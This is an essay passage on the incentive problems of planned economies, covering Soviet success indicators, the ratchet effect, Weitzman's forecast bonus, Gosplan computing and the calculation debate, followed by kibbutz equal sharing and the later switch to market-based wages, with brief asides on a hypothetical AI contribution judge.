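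Suppose a factory makes 1,000 pumps a year at 100 roubles each. It changes the handle and gets approval to charge 120 roubles for the "new" pump. The value of its output rises from 100,000 to 120,000 roubles, although it still makes 1,000 pumps. Statisticians were meant to remove inflation by valuing everything at the prices of an earlier year. But the new pump had no earlier price, so its inflated price entered the figures and the economy seemed to have grown.

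The CIA recalculated industrial growth mainly from physical quantities, such as tonnes of steel. Its growth rates were one to two percentage points a year below the official ones in most periods. The difference was greater for machinery, where models changed often and officials found it hard to tell real improvements from cosmetic ones. From 1966 to 1970, machinery output officially grew by 11.7 per cent a year, or about 74 per cent in total, while the CIA estimated 7 per cent a year, or about 40 per cent in total.

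In 1977, Soviet industry officially grew by 5.7 per cent, slightly above the planned 5.6 per cent, yet more than two thirds of the products with published figures missed their targets. In the five years to 1975, the machinery industry officially fulfilled its plan, but only two of the 20 machinery products in the CIA's sample met their targets, both of which were set in roubles.

Some of the excess growth came from double counting. Industrial output includes cement once if it goes straight from the cement works to a building site, but twice if it goes first to a factory that makes concrete panels, because the value of the panels includes the cement. The CIA thought double counting mattered less than hidden inflation, but could not separate the two.

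The CIA was not a neutral observer, and because it measured quantities, it may have missed improvements in quality. But the Russian economist Grigorii Khanin, a critic of the official statistics, arrived at the same average growth rate as the CIA for 1950 to 1987, according to Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*. The official figures put national income in 1987 at 10.8 times its 1950 level, compared with 5.8 times in the CIA's estimates.

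Almost everyone who could have stopped hidden inflation benefited from it. Managers earned bonuses, ministries met their own plans, and the leadership could advertise the success of socialism. The customers paid more for their pumps but often could not buy them elsewhere.

### Did managers follow a single number?

Some economists think this picture makes the Soviet manager too mechanical. In *Economic Innovation and Economic Management* (1978), the American economist David Granick points out that bonuses made up only 4 per cent of the earnings of managers and professional staff in heavy industry in the autumn of 1934. Promotion and demotion mattered much more. In the branches of heavy industry for which he had figures for 1934 and 1936, between 25 and 34 per cent of directors had been in their posts for less than a year. Of the directors who moved between January 1934 and March 1937 and whose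 next job is known, 39 per cent went to a lower position.

Managers' careers depended on what superiors, party officials and the secret police thought of their overall performance and political promise, so a manager who met the output target with useless goods might still suffer for it. Granick nevertheless thinks that managers concentrated on gross output because they expected their superiors to give it the most weight. A broad judgement can thus have much the same effect as a single indicator if the people being judged know what the judge values most.

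Granick's argument about bonuses is also strongest for the early and middle 1930s. Bonuses rose to 11 per cent of managerial earnings by 1940, and to two or three times that share during the war and just after it. Most of Harrison's fraud cases come from these later decades, when missing a target cost managers considerably more.

The system also produced a great deal of real growth. On the Western estimates Harrison uses, Soviet income per head grew by 3.5 per cent a year from 1964 to 1973, about as fast as in western Europe, and was slowly catching up with the United States. After 1973 it grew by less than 1 per cent a year. Managers worked to success indicators in both periods, so distorted targets alone cannot explain the slowdown. In a later summary, Harrison judges that the Soviet economy began and ended at about the world average, but gave the state far more military power than its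 wealth would suggest.

The government got better results from the goods it cared about most. Nutter and colleagues doubt that factories closely tied to defence could falsify much of their output, and expect the worst distortions in consumer goods, where checks were weakest. The armed forces posted their own inspectors in weapons factories, with the power to refuse bad equipment. The Chelyabinsk tank factory lied about its dates, but it did build the tanks. Civilian customers were often glad to get anything, and they seldom complained because they were afraid of offending their supplier.

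## Reforms and simulations: would better formulas and more computing have fixed it?

Soviet leaders knew about most of these distortions. They changed the success indicators repeatedly from 1965 and tried to computerise the plan from the late 1960s. F. I. Kushnirsky worked for almost 14 years at a research institute of Gosplan, the state planning committee, and emigrated in 1979. His 1982 study, *Soviet Planning*, describes a recurring cycle in which planners introduced an indicator as a remedy, its faults became obvious, specialists wrote memos about them, and after a few years another indicator replaced it. He blamed the economic system and thought most planners were competent. A former colleague might be expected to take this view, but he supports it with plenty of detail.

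### Sales and profit instead of gross output

Before 1965, a factory's main target was usually the gross value of its output, which included unfinished goods, so it could meet its plan with half-built machines. The reform of October 1965, championed by the prime minister, Aleksei Kosygin, replaced gross output with sales revenue, so goods counted only once a customer had accepted them. Profit became the other main indicator. Moscow stopped setting targets for costs and labour productivity and controlled only the total wage bill. Factories had to pay a charge on their capital but could keep part of the remaining profit for bonuses, investment and social facilities.

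Sales would have been a much better indicator if customers had been less afraid of offending their suppliers. Kushnirsky points out that a supplier could wreck a customer's own plan by delivering late. Sales revenue also included the cost of materials, so factories still gained by sewing jackets from expensive cloth. Machine-builders could exceed their targets in roubles while making fewer machines than planned. Energy producers about to miss their annual target pressed other enterprises to take as much energy as possible, until planners abolished the sales indicator for electricity and gas in 1974 and 1975.

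Profit depended heavily on the prices that officials set. In the clothing industry, the best enterprises were about four times as profitable as the worst, and planners could not remove the gap by adjusting prices. The charge on capital had little effect because a successful factory had to hand its leftover profit to the state anyway, and an unsuccessful one received a subsidy. The leftover profit was sometimes eight to ten times as large as the charge.

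According to *The Responsive Economy*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, managers could not respond flexibly to the reform because they had no power to set prices. Yet the average price of machine tools rose by 42.5 per cent between 1975 and 1980. Both can be true, because a factory could charge more for a supposedly new model even though it could not raise the price of an old one that customers wanted more of.

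Supporters of the reform expected to see its full effect within four to five years, according to *Problems of Raising Efficiency*, a Soviet text from around 1967. By 1973 planners were already taking powers back. Costs had risen quickly, so they restored labour productivity targets, and in 1976 they added a target for the share of high-quality goods. The number of products that planners allotted centrally had fallen from about 4,000 before the reform to 2,700 in 1968–70, but it was back to almost 4,000 by 1981.

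One later correction, a method from 1976–77, was quite well designed. Suppose a factory should deliver pumps worth 600 roubles and valves worth 400, but delivers pumps worth 750 and valves worth 300 because pumps are easier to make. Its sales are 1,050 roubles, above the plan of 1,000. Planners would subtract the missing 100 roubles' worth of valves from the plan and calculate the bonus as if the factory had sold only 900. In 1979 this method reduced bonus funds by 128 million roubles, but Kushnirsky reports little effect on deliveries. Planners changed plans and delivery terms so often during the year that they had trouble telling which factories had broken their contracts.

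### Net output

In 1979 the government stopped using sales revenue to set most bonuses. The main indicators became deliveries, quality and labour productivity, and planners now measured productivity by *net output* per employee. Net output leaves out the value of materials, so it removes the advantage of using expensive cloth.

Many factories could not work out their actual net output because they did not know how to divide overheads among products. Gosplan therefore fixed a standard figure for each product:

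net output = production wages × (1 + overhead ratio) + standard profit.

Suppose the wages for sewing a jacket are 10 roubles, managers and support staff add 5 roubles, and the standard profit is 5 roubles. The jacket's net output is 10 + 5 + 5, or 20 roubles, whether the cloth costs 30 roubles or 80.

Kushnirsky predicted that factories would now choose products that needed a lot of labour. If the workshop has cloth for only 100 jackets but has workers to spare, it can embroider them. If embroidery triples the labour and the standard profit, each jacket adds 60 roubles to net output instead of 20, even if nobody wants embroidered jackets. The government limited the number of employees to discourage this, but the limit would not stop a factory that already had too many. Kushnirsky was writing in 1981, too early to know what managers would do.

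### The ratchet effect

Even a perfect indicator would not have removed the ratchet effect. Planners used current performance to set future targets, so managers hid what their factories could do. The American economist Martin Weitzman (1979), in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives*, called this way of setting targets "an almost universal feature of economic planning".

The effect applied to materials too. Gosplan based each factory's allowance on what it had used the year before, minus a compulsory reduction. A factory that used 100 kg of steel per machine and found a way to use 90 would get an allowance below 90 the next year. If it kept the discovery to itself, it could "save" a kilogram or two every year for several years. Kushnirsky writes that factories kept their allowances high enough to absorb the cuts.

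Planners also tried to find out what factories could really produce. From the late 1960s, Kushnirsky's institute looked for a formula to measure how demanding a plan was. One proposal multiplied labour productivity by the share of capacity in use, and another took the square root of their sum. After more than ten years, the official instructions were for ministries to choose one or two existing indicators, depending on the industry. The institute also sent teams to inspect factories, and Kushnirsky considered these inspections at least more successful than the formulas.

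An AI system with access to machine logs could do much of the inspectors' work, and managers have little to hide when everyone knows their factory's capacity. Measuring people's capacity would be harder. A camera can record how many rows a villager weeds, but not how many more she could have weeded, so her score still reveals her ability only if she chooses to show it.

Competition can protect people from the ratchet. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment in which workers held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market. Competition nearly eliminated this, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. In a competitive market, someone whose employer raises the requirements can look for another employer. People whose income came from a single national AI judge would not have that option.

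A promise can also help. In 1967 the authorities told the Shchekino Chemical Combine, a fertiliser plant south of Moscow, that its wage fund would stay the same for three years even if it employed fewer people. Normally the fund would have shrunk with the workforce, but now the plant could use the savings for bonuses and local development. According to Nealy's *The Shchekino Method* (2025), the plant released 1,039 of its 6,800 workers within four years, and its director reported that labour productivity rose by 226 per cent.

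Cutting staff can explain only a small part of that rise. Producing the same output with 15 per cent fewer workers would raise productivity by about 18 per cent, so most of the increase must have come from higher output, probably because of new equipment. Still, the plant had evidently employed many people it did not need, and the promise gave it a reason to admit this.

The method was hard to extend because the state guaranteed everyone a job. The Shchekino plant itself found other vacancies for 501 of the released workers and sent 220 to a new factory nearby. Nealy's archival research shows that versions of the experiment covered 15.5 million workers by 1978, although Kushnirsky thought it had faded by the early 1970s. But in 1978 those enterprises released just over 180,000 people, about 1.2 per cent of their workforce.

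### A bonus for honest forecasts

Planners needed to know in advance what each factory would produce, since other factories depended on it. Under the old rules, managers had an incentive to give low forecasts so they would get easy targets. In 1971 the government introduced a bonus rule meant to reward honest forecasts. Weitzman worked out the mathematics of the rule in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976).

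The planners suggest a target, and the manager then makes a forecast, which becomes the factory's plan. With simple numbers, the bonus is

base + 2 × (forecast − target) + 1 for each unit above the forecast, or − 3 for each unit below it.

Suppose the target is 100 and the manager knows the factory can produce 120. Three possible forecasts pay as follows, leaving out the base.

| Forecast | For the forecast | For the result | Total |
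|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 20 | +10 | 30 |
| 120 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 130 | 60 | −30 | 30 |

The manager earns the most by forecasting honestly. If he forecasts too low, he gets 1 instead of 2 for each unit above his forecast, and if he forecasts too high, the penalty of 3 for each missing unit exceeds the 2 he gets for promising it.

The rule also works when the manager is unsure how much he will produce. If he raises his forecast by a unit, he gains 1 if output is high enough (2 for the promise, less the 1 he would have received anyway) and loses 1 if it isn't (3 less 2). He should therefore keep raising it until he is as likely to miss it as to meet it. If the penalty were 6 instead of 3, he would lose 4 by falling short, and would choose a forecast that he had an 80 per cent chance of meeting. Planners can therefore make forecasts more or less cautious by changing the penalty. Weitzman found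 no evidence that they had seriously analysed what the rates should be.

The calculation changes if next year's target equals this year's result. A manager who honestly forecasts and produces 120 gets 40 this year. Next year's target is 120, so he gets nothing for doing the same again. If he forecasts and produces 100 this year, then reveals the full 120 next year, he gets nothing this year and 40 next year.

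| | First-year bonus | Second-year bonus | Total bonus | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest in both years | 40 | 0 | 40 | 240 |
| Holds back, then reveals capacity | 0 | 40 | 40 | 220 |

Both managers earn 40, but the one who held back did less work. If forecasts were accurate, the total bonus over five years would be twice the difference between the fifth year's output and the original target, regardless of output in the first four years.

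Weitzman left this problem out of his calculations for simplicity, and Snowberger (1977) began to analyse it with a two-period version. But Weitzman pointed out that the new rule made the ratchet much weaker, because planners were supposed to fix the targets and rates for five years. If the target stayed at 100, an honest manager would earn 40 a year, or 200 in all, and one who held back throughout would earn nothing. The temptation to hold back would return mainly towards the end, when planners were preparing the next plan.

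The scheme then depended on whether planners kept their word. The instructions allowed them, in vague terms, to reassign targets in extraordinary situations, and in the past they had altered bonus schemes when some enterprises earned much more than others. Kushnirsky reports that when the 1965 reformers paid a higher rate for planned output than for output above the plan, enterprises set even lower targets than before. One reason he gives is that managers could make up for the lower rate by exceeding the plan by more. That doesn't work in the example, where a manager who forecasts 100 and produces 120 gets 20 instead of 40. His other reason, that a higher target was riskier because the authorities punished managers who missed it, is more convincing. In lecture slides on Weitzman's model, Grigoriadis attributes the failure of self-chosen targets to the ratchet effect.

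The model also assumes that the factory's inputs and product mix are fixed. A manager could honestly forecast 120 tonnes and then produce 120 tonnes of thick steel sheet.

### Computers at Gosplan and the network nobody built

The arithmetic of planning was difficult. By 1981 Gosplan was drawing up about 2,000 *material balances*, tables that compare the supply of a product with its planned uses, and ministries were producing another 25,000. If planners wanted more lorries, they needed more steel, which required more coal, which required more mining equipment, which required more steel. They did thousands of these calculations by hand.

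In the late 1960s Gosplan began work on a computer system known by its Russian initials, ASPR. It was to have more than 50 subsystems, and its promoters said mathematical optimisation would replace most ordinary calculation. The official in charge later admitted that about 90 per cent of the work on annual plans was simple data processing. Different teams designed their parts separately, so staff still had to process some data by hand between one computer and the next. In 1973 Kushnirsky suggested first building a central model to which the other parts could connect. A leading designer sharply rejected the idea, but Gosplan officially started such a model in 1980. Kushnirsky also noticed that the programmers had to copy existing planning practice, because Gosplan would not pay for anything else.

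In the early 1960s, the Kyiv cyberneticist Viktor Glushkov had proposed a much larger system called OGAS, or All-State Automated System. It would have linked a computer centre in Moscow to perhaps 200 regional centres and as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. The historian Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), attributes its failure largely to rivalry among ministries, which did not want to give up control of their information. The finance minister opposed OGAS at a Politburo meeting in October 1970, and the leadership approved only separate systems for individual enterprises and ministries.

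Some of the separate systems were useful. Nealy describes one that the Shchekino plant installed in 1970 to control the production of formalin, a chemical solution. It sent temperatures and pressures to a computer centre in Moscow, which returned instructions for workers to carry out. A second system, from 1974, saved the plant an estimated 125,000 roubles in its first year, mostly in raw materials. These systems relied on instrument readings, but OGAS would also have needed honest figures for spare capacity and stocks, which managers had good reasons to conceal. Nobody built OGAS, so we cannot know how much false reporting it would have detected.

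### The calculation debate

Economists were arguing about whether planning could work long before computers existed. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not compare ways of producing something, because it would have no market prices for machines and materials. It might build a bridge with more steel or more concrete, but it could not tell which was cheaper for society. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange answered that a planning board could set prices itself, raising them when a good was scarce and lowering them when there was a surplus.

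Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist, and Allin Cottrell, an economist, offered a different answer in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). They held that a lack of computing power had been the main technical obstacle to detailed planning, and that modern computers had removed it. Their calculation starts with the goods people want and works backwards. Suppose a tonne of steel takes a tonne of coal to make, and mining a tonne of coal uses up 0.1 tonnes of steel. People want 80 tonnes of steel and 100 tonnes of coal for final use. The planner needs two totals that satisfy

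steel = 80 + 0.1 × coal, and coal = 100 + steel.

If the computer starts with 80 tonnes of steel and 100 of coal and puts these figures into the right-hand sides, it gets 90 and 180. The next rounds give 98 and 190, then 99 and 198. The totals soon settle at 100 and 200.

Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, found it easy to plan for up to 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 consumer goods with the same method on ordinary computers. Each day, every factory would report its input needs and every citizen their demands, and the system would recalculate the plan overnight.

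Cockshott and Cottrell also proposed a way to find out whether people wanted the goods. Workers would receive labour tokens, similar to Marx's certificates, but shops would set prices so that all the stock sold. If hats that took 14 hours to make sold for only 8 hours' worth of tokens, the planners would make fewer hats. This would avoid the unsold hats that a labour exchange could end up with. Part of the information would then come from what people chose to buy at those prices, even in an economy without private firms.

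Hayek had raised a deeper objection in 1945, arguing that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people and that much of it concerns particular times and places. A shipping agent knows which ship is leaving half-empty, and a mechanic knows which machine will soon break down. People often cannot put what they know into words. In a 1968 lecture, Hayek added that competition reveals facts that nobody would otherwise know. A family may not know how much extra it would pay for a quieter flat until it sees two flats at different rents.

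Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), apply this argument to AI. They distinguish aggregating information (combining what people have already revealed) from eliciting it (getting people to reveal it). Computers have made it possible to combine far more data without a market, but they think it is unclear how even advanced AI could replace markets in eliciting what people know. On the stronger view they take from Hayek, some of the information does not exist until a person makes a choice at a price.

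Samothrakis accepts that the argument about knowledge is "still very valid", but thinks it matters less for necessities such as food, shelter and electricity, because most people want them and demand changes slowly enough for a computer to forecast. This is plausible for bread but much less so for a product nobody has invented yet. He also assumes that everyone in the plan has an interest in cooperating, but Soviet factory managers had no such interest.

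An AI system might learn some unspoken preferences by watching what people do, such as a family always opening the windows on the quiet side of its house. But a family that knew its behaviour would affect its allocation might open different windows. Choices at a price are harder to fake because the chooser has to pay. For the same reason, kibbutzim that introduced pay differences could use outside wages as a guide, but a planner for the whole world would have none to copy.

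The argument is much weaker for family care, free software and other unpaid contributions, because no prices show what they are worth. Goldstein and Salib themselves regard market failure as the crucial question. An AI judge that valued only this kind of work might add information without replacing what prices already provide. It would still need honest answers from the hospitals, which might exaggerate the value of the programmer's work if somebody else paid for it.

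### A simulated planner

A recent computer simulation seems at first to favour planning. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) simulated economies with 150 sectors, ten regions and seven groups of people with different needs. A central planner saw demand with some random error, used the input-output method to calculate the required output, and gave priority to essential sectors. In the market version, 140 firms adjusted their output over ten rounds as prices responded to shortages. A third version, the "meta-market", had smoother prices and hedged more strongly against shortages.

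The program also subjected each economy to a mixture of disruptions, such as corruption, cyberattacks and bureaucratic delay. It scored the result on 11 kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, poor quality and pollution, so a lower score is better. It repeated the scoring with different weights.

| Economies tested | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 initial economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
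| 5 further economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| 100 extra economies | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |

The planner performed best in every economy. In a simulated fuel crisis, it left about 8 per cent of essential demand unmet, compared with 78 per cent for the market and 67 per cent for the meta-market. A search for disruptions that would make the planner perform worse than the meta-market found none, though it tried only 18 steps in each of five cases.

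Fernández Salguero explains why these results are weak evidence about real economies. The program assigned firms to sectors at random, so in a typical simulated economy 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm, and none could enter. The planner covered every sector. It also knew the production technology, and the program fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. Despite the paper's title, the simulation did not test polycentric planning, in which many local bodies make their own decisions. The planner received regional information as an average, and the regions decided nothing.

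Nobody in the main simulation could lie to the planner, so no factory hid its capacity and no region exaggerated its needs. The planner's information did contain random errors, which averaged about 3 per cent for estimated demand. A separate test let 1,500 participants report their needs to an allocator, which penalised reports that differed too much from an audit. Those who lied exaggerated by between 15 and 140 per cent. The audit caught 91 per cent of the exaggerations, and lying left participants worse off on average.

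But the test compared a world where everyone was honest with one where everyone exaggerated, so it missed the most tempting lie, which is to exaggerate slightly while everyone else is honest. Each participant's allocation depended on their report divided by the average report. If everyone asks for 20 per cent more, nobody gets more, but someone who exaggerates alone does. The main penalty applied only when a report was more than 24 per cent away from the audit figure. By the test's formula, a participant with average needs and an accurate audit who alone exaggerates by 20 per cent raises their payoff from 1 to about 1.18.

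### What today's computers could have changed

With today's computers, Gosplan could have made its plans consistent. When it raised the target for lorries, it could have recalculated the steel, coal and mining equipment needed the same night. Fewer factories would have stood idle because they lacked parts, and managers would have had less reason to hoard. The delivery rule of 1976–77 might have worked much better, because planners with a good database could have distinguished a factory that broke its contract from one whose orders the ministry had changed in June. AI could have detected some invented output, such as the lorry depot's false journeys, and used a far more detailed measure than roubles of sales.

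The ratchet would have been harder to fix. A computer can calculate Weitzman's bonus, but it cannot stop the government from raising the target once officials learn that the factory can produce 120. Keeping the three-year promise to the Shchekino plant depended on officials' willingness to leave the savings alone, which required no computer. Better information may even tempt officials to break such promises, because it shows them how much they could take.

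Computing could not have given customers a second supplier either. An AI system could have collected complaints about bad pumps, perhaps anonymously, and more customers might then have dared to complain. But the complaints would have helped only if the ministry had acted on them, and its own plan depended on counting the pumps as sold.

Someone also has to choose the computer's goals. In the 2026 simulation, a programmer labelled at least 18 sectors essential and set the planner to serve them first. In a real economy, people working in the other sectors would have wanted a say in which sectors came first.

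## Natural experiments: kibbutz equality, job rotation and the change to wages

A kibbutz is a voluntary community in Israel, originally a farm and later often a factory too, whose members traditionally owned nearly everything in common. Settlers founded the first one, Degania, in 1910, and by the early 2000s there were 268, with about 120,000 members. For most of the twentieth century, kibbutzim paid every member the same regardless of their work, a rule called *equal sharing*, so they did not have to decide whose work was worth more. From the late 1990s most of them replaced equal sharing with wages, but in different years, so economists could compare kibbutzim that had changed with those that had not yet changed.

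### Taking turns

Under equal sharing, a kibbutz's factory manager and its laundry workers had the same standard of living. The kibbutz fed members in a common dining hall and gave out housing, clothing and medical care according to need. Members with jobs in town handed their salaries over to the kibbutz.

A work organiser assigned members to jobs and could move them to less popular ones. Members took turns on a roster for chores that hardly anyone wanted, such as serving meals or milking on Saturdays. At one kibbutz in the 1990s, everybody under 60 had to work one weekend a month. With a roster, nobody has to decide how much bookkeeping an hour of dishwashing is worth, because the bookkeeper washes dishes too. But rotation only works for jobs that people can learn quickly, and it takes members away from their regular work.

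Members received equal pay, but they still ranked one another's contributions, and sociologists found clear differences in prestige and influence. The rosters did not end the division of labour between men and women. *Women in the Kibbutz* (1975), by Lionel Tiger and Joseph Shepher, showed that women did most of the cooking, laundry and childcare, while men did most of the farm and factory work.

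### Rotating the managers

Kibbutzim also rotated their managers to prevent a permanent ruling group from forming. The treasurer, the general secretary and the heads of farm branches and factories usually served two or three years.

The most favourable evidence on rotation comes from *Organizational Effects of Managerial Turnover in Kibbutz Production Branches* (1978), by the Israeli social scientist Uriel Leviatan. He studied 33 farm branches and 27 factories, using documents, interviews and questionnaires to all their workers. Units that rotated their managers were at least as effective as those that did not, and their workers were more involved and more creative, and knew more about the work. There were also more people capable of managing than posts to fill, and a long time in office sometimes did harm.

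But nobody had assigned some branches to rotate managers and others not to. A branch where many people understood the work could easily change its manager, so shared knowledge may have made rotation possible rather than resulted from it.

Reuven Shapira, an anthropologist who lived on a kibbutz for fifty years and held management posts there, is much more critical of rotation. He argues that it removed good managers just when members had learned to trust them. Their inexperienced successors often depended on former office-holders who still knew how everything worked. The heads of the federations, the organisations that kibbutzim ran jointly, escaped rotation and stayed in their posts for decades. A manager whose term was ending needed their favour to get another good job. Yitzhak Tabenkin, who led one of the main kibbutz movements, formally retired in 1961 but still defeated his successors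 on major policy questions in 1967.

Shapira's evidence is detailed, but it consists largely of case histories that he selected and interpreted himself, and it cannot show how the same kibbutzim would have fared with permanent managers. The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to, because Leviatan studied branches and factories, where many workers could learn what the manager knew, while Shapira mainly criticises national and regional bodies that ordinary members rarely saw. A government that used an AI judge might likewise rotate the officials who supervised it, but if the same engineers maintained the model for twenty years, the officials would probably come to depend on them.

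### Why members kept working

Kibbutz members worked long hours, although the theory of team production would predict a great deal of slacking. An average kibbutz had 440 members, so each received almost nothing from an extra hour of their own work. The economist Ran Abramitzky compared people aged 25 to 64 in the Israeli censuses of 1961, 1972, 1983 and 1995. In every census, kibbutz members reported a longer working week than Jewish Israelis in towns or in other rural areas. Part of the difference may come from what counted as work, since cooking dinner was work for a kibbutz cook but not for a Tel Aviv clerk cooking at home. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with widespread idleness.

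Members could easily see who was working. They could count the bags of oranges a neighbour picked, and they would meet the same neighbour at dinner. Those who hadn't seen for themselves heard through gossip. Abramitzky (2005), in *The Limits of Equality*, repeats a Degania veteran's story about a man who shirked. Nobody said anything to him, but the atmosphere around him in the dining hall that evening led him to leave the kibbutz the next morning. Hard workers could also gain respect and a turn in a leading post.

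Kibbutzim also chose their members carefully. An applicant usually lived on the kibbutz for a year or two before the members voted on admitting them. From the mid-1980s a central organisation screened applicants and turned away people with especially little education or skill. Kibbutzim rarely expelled members, partly because they would have had to expel the members' families too.

Social pressure seems to have worked better on hours than on quality. In a 2005 survey, members of more equal kibbutzim rated their community's work ethic lower, even when Abramitzky compared kibbutzim of similar wealth, though they rated its social atmosphere higher. Neighbours can see someone go home early more easily than they can see careless work, so gossip, like incentive pay, favours the parts of a job that are easy to observe (the multitask problem).

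Abramitzky found that, after allowing for other differences, large kibbutzim gave up equal sharing no more readily than small ones. This weakens the simplest explanation for its decline, which is shirking, because people in a large community know less about one another and shirking should have been a bigger problem there. He suggests that all kibbutzim were small enough for social pressure to work, as even the largest had only a little over 1,000 members. We therefore cannot tell from this finding whether equal sharing could work in a town of 50,000.

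### Who left

A more serious threat came from members who could earn more elsewhere. Abramitzky followed 1,577 people who lived on a kibbutz in 1983, and 343 of them, more than a fifth, had left by 1995. Educated and skilled members were the most likely to leave. This pattern was stronger than among other rural Israelis, so the general attraction of cities for skilled people does not fully explain it. People who joined a kibbutz had earned about 20 per cent less beforehand than those who did not join, although the sample included only 90 joiners.

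Leaving was expensive because houses and savings were held in common, and members received only a modest sum when they left. In his 2005 paper, Abramitzky treats this common wealth as what made equality possible. People join before they know how much they will be able to earn, and equal sharing insures them against having low earning ability. Those who later find they could earn more elsewhere are tempted to leave.

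Suppose half the members of a kibbutz could earn 10,000 shekels a month, inside or outside, and the other half 6,000. Equal sharing gives everyone 8,000. The high earners lose 2,000 a month by staying, so they stay only if using the common houses, gardens and swimming pool is worth at least that much to them. If a financial crisis cuts that value to 1,000, they leave, and the remaining members have 6,000 each. The kibbutz can prevent this by paying the high earners 9,000 and the others 7,000. The high earners then have 9,000 plus amenities worth 1,000, which matches what they could earn outside, and the others are still better off than they would be alone. A richer kibbutz can therefore share income more equally.

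A debt crisis allowed Abramitzky to test this. Many kibbutzim had borrowed heavily in the early 1980s, when high inflation made loans cheap. When the government stopped the inflation in 1985, interest rates rose sharply and these kibbutzim could not repay their debts. The later version of *The Limits of Equality* reports that wealthier kibbutzim lost fewer members and kept a higher degree of equality. The test is not perfect, because poor management had caused some of the debt, and a badly run kibbutz might have abandoned equality anyway. The 2005 draft found no effect of ideology, but Abramitzky's later analysis found that kibbutzim in the more socialist of the two main movements were almost 20 percentage points more likely to keep equal sharing.

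Kibbutz members, unlike members of a Chinese production team, could leave, and this limited how far a kibbutz could go against their interests. A kibbutz that asked too much of its engineers would lose them. But the freedom to leave gives less protection to people who can earn little elsewhere. A 60-year-old laundry worker with no savings could hardly use the threat of leaving to bargain, however much the others relied on clean clothes. Kibbutzim also made leaving harder by limiting education. For many years they discouraged members from taking the school-leaving exams and did not allow them to go to college. In the 1970s they began to let members study subjects that the kibbutz needed, such as agronomy, but not law.

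If a national AI judge undervalued nursing, nurses could protect themselves in this way only if they could emigrate or find work that the judge did not score. The people best able to do either might be those the market already paid well.

### Small payments and constant bargaining

Some kibbutzim began by paying members only for extra work. In 1997 researchers interviewed 33 people at three of these kibbutzim, which they gave pseudonyms. At "Noam", 60 members had left and more than half of the remaining 140 were at least 60 years old, so the kibbutz lacked people to work on Saturdays. It first paid members for weeding the cotton fields, then also for Saturday milking, a nurse's weekend duty and shifts in the kibbutz discotheque.

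This annoyed the managers, who worked too late to earn any of the new money. Noam therefore set up a yearly bonus fund and divided it by points. Members earned points for seniority, holding public office, managing a branch, and having an outside job that paid at least 6,000 shekels a month. Those with the most points received 2,000 shekels in 1996, then worth about $500. Some members thought the points corrected an injustice, while others thought they officially ended equality.

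"Chen" paid for overtime only in its productive branches. Factory workers got nearly all the overtime, because the factory decided who could do it. One member resigned from the grocery shop, which offered no overtime, and looked for a job that did. The kibbutz nurse spent a year negotiating to have Saturday duty and membership of the mental health committee count as overtime, though members had traditionally done such work out of public spirit.

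More than seven years after payment for work began, none of the three kibbutzim had a rule that satisfied its members. Thirty-three interviews at three troubled kibbutzim cannot show that every community would quarrel like this. But Noam's points were a small-scale contribution score, and its members disagreed about whether committee work deserved pay at all. An AI judge could have recorded exactly how long the nurse sat on the committee, but that would not have settled the disagreement.

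### Wages copied from outside

By 1998, only 11 of 226 kibbutzim paid different salaries for different jobs. Most of the others followed over the next few years, and about 15 per cent still had full equal sharing in 2004. Besides the debts, the kibbutzim faced a boom in Israel's technology industry, which had raised the salaries skilled members could earn in the cities.

The reformed kibbutzim avoided most of the bargaining seen at Noam and Chen by basing pay on market wages. *How Responsive is Investment in Schooling to Changes in Redistributive Policies* (Abramitzky and Lavy, 2014) reports that about a quarter of members had outside employers and, after the reform, largely kept their salaries. The kibbutz paid members who worked inside it according to what other Israelis with a similar occupation, education, skill and experience earned. It then deducted a "kibbutz tax", which paid for a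 minimum income for older members and very low earners. Members faced marginal tax rates of between 20 and 50 per cent, compared with 100 per cent under equal sharing.

Suppose bookkeepers in Haifa earn 9,000 shekels a month and laundry workers earn 4,000. A kibbutz with a minimum income of 5,000 credits its bookkeeper with 9,000, takes 20 per cent, and leaves her with 7,200. It credits the laundry worker with 4,000 and adds 1,000 from the 1,800 in tax. Members have to agree on how much to share, by setting the tax and the minimum, but they don't have to agree on whether bookkeeping is worth more than laundry, because the credits follow outside wages. A laundry worker who thinks 4,000 is too low has a complaint about the Israeli labour market rather than about other members' judgement.

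The kibbutzim therefore changed to unequal pay without building a contribution score of their own or measuring how well each person worked. Two members who milked cows and had the same experience would receive the same wage, even if one was careless. Members could still argue about which outside job was the right comparison, but this left far less to dispute than if a committee had valued every task from scratch.

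The method also brought the outside market's pay differences into the kibbutz. Using national labour surveys, Abramitzky and Lavy found that women, on kibbutzim and elsewhere, tended to work in occupations that paid around 20 per cent less than men's. Under equal sharing, this had not affected their income. An AI judge meant to reward care work better than the market does could not copy market wages.

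### Effects on schooling

Under equal sharing, a student who worked hard at school could expect no extra income on the kibbutz. Abramitzky and Lavy asked whether students changed their behaviour once education could raise their income. They compared 74 kibbutzim that reformed their pay between 1998 and 2000 with 33 that waited until 2003 or 2004. In each group, they compared students who started tenth grade in 1995 and 1996, before any of these reforms, with students who started in 1999 and 2000, when only the early group had changed. If school results improved more in the early group, the reform is a likely reason.

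This comparison has several strengths. The two groups of students had similar backgrounds, and before the reforms their results were similar and improving at the same rate. Most attended high schools outside the kibbutz with students from other communities, so a change in teaching is an unlikely explanation. When Abramitzky and Lavy ran the same calculation on two sets of students who both started before the reforms, they found almost no effect.

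After the reform, the share of students who completed high school rose by 3.3 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Average marks in the school-leaving exams rose by 3.55 points, from 70.6. The share who qualified for university rose by 6 percentage points, though this estimate was only marginally significant. The share who earned the school-leaving certificate rose by 4.9 percentage points, but this could have been due to chance.

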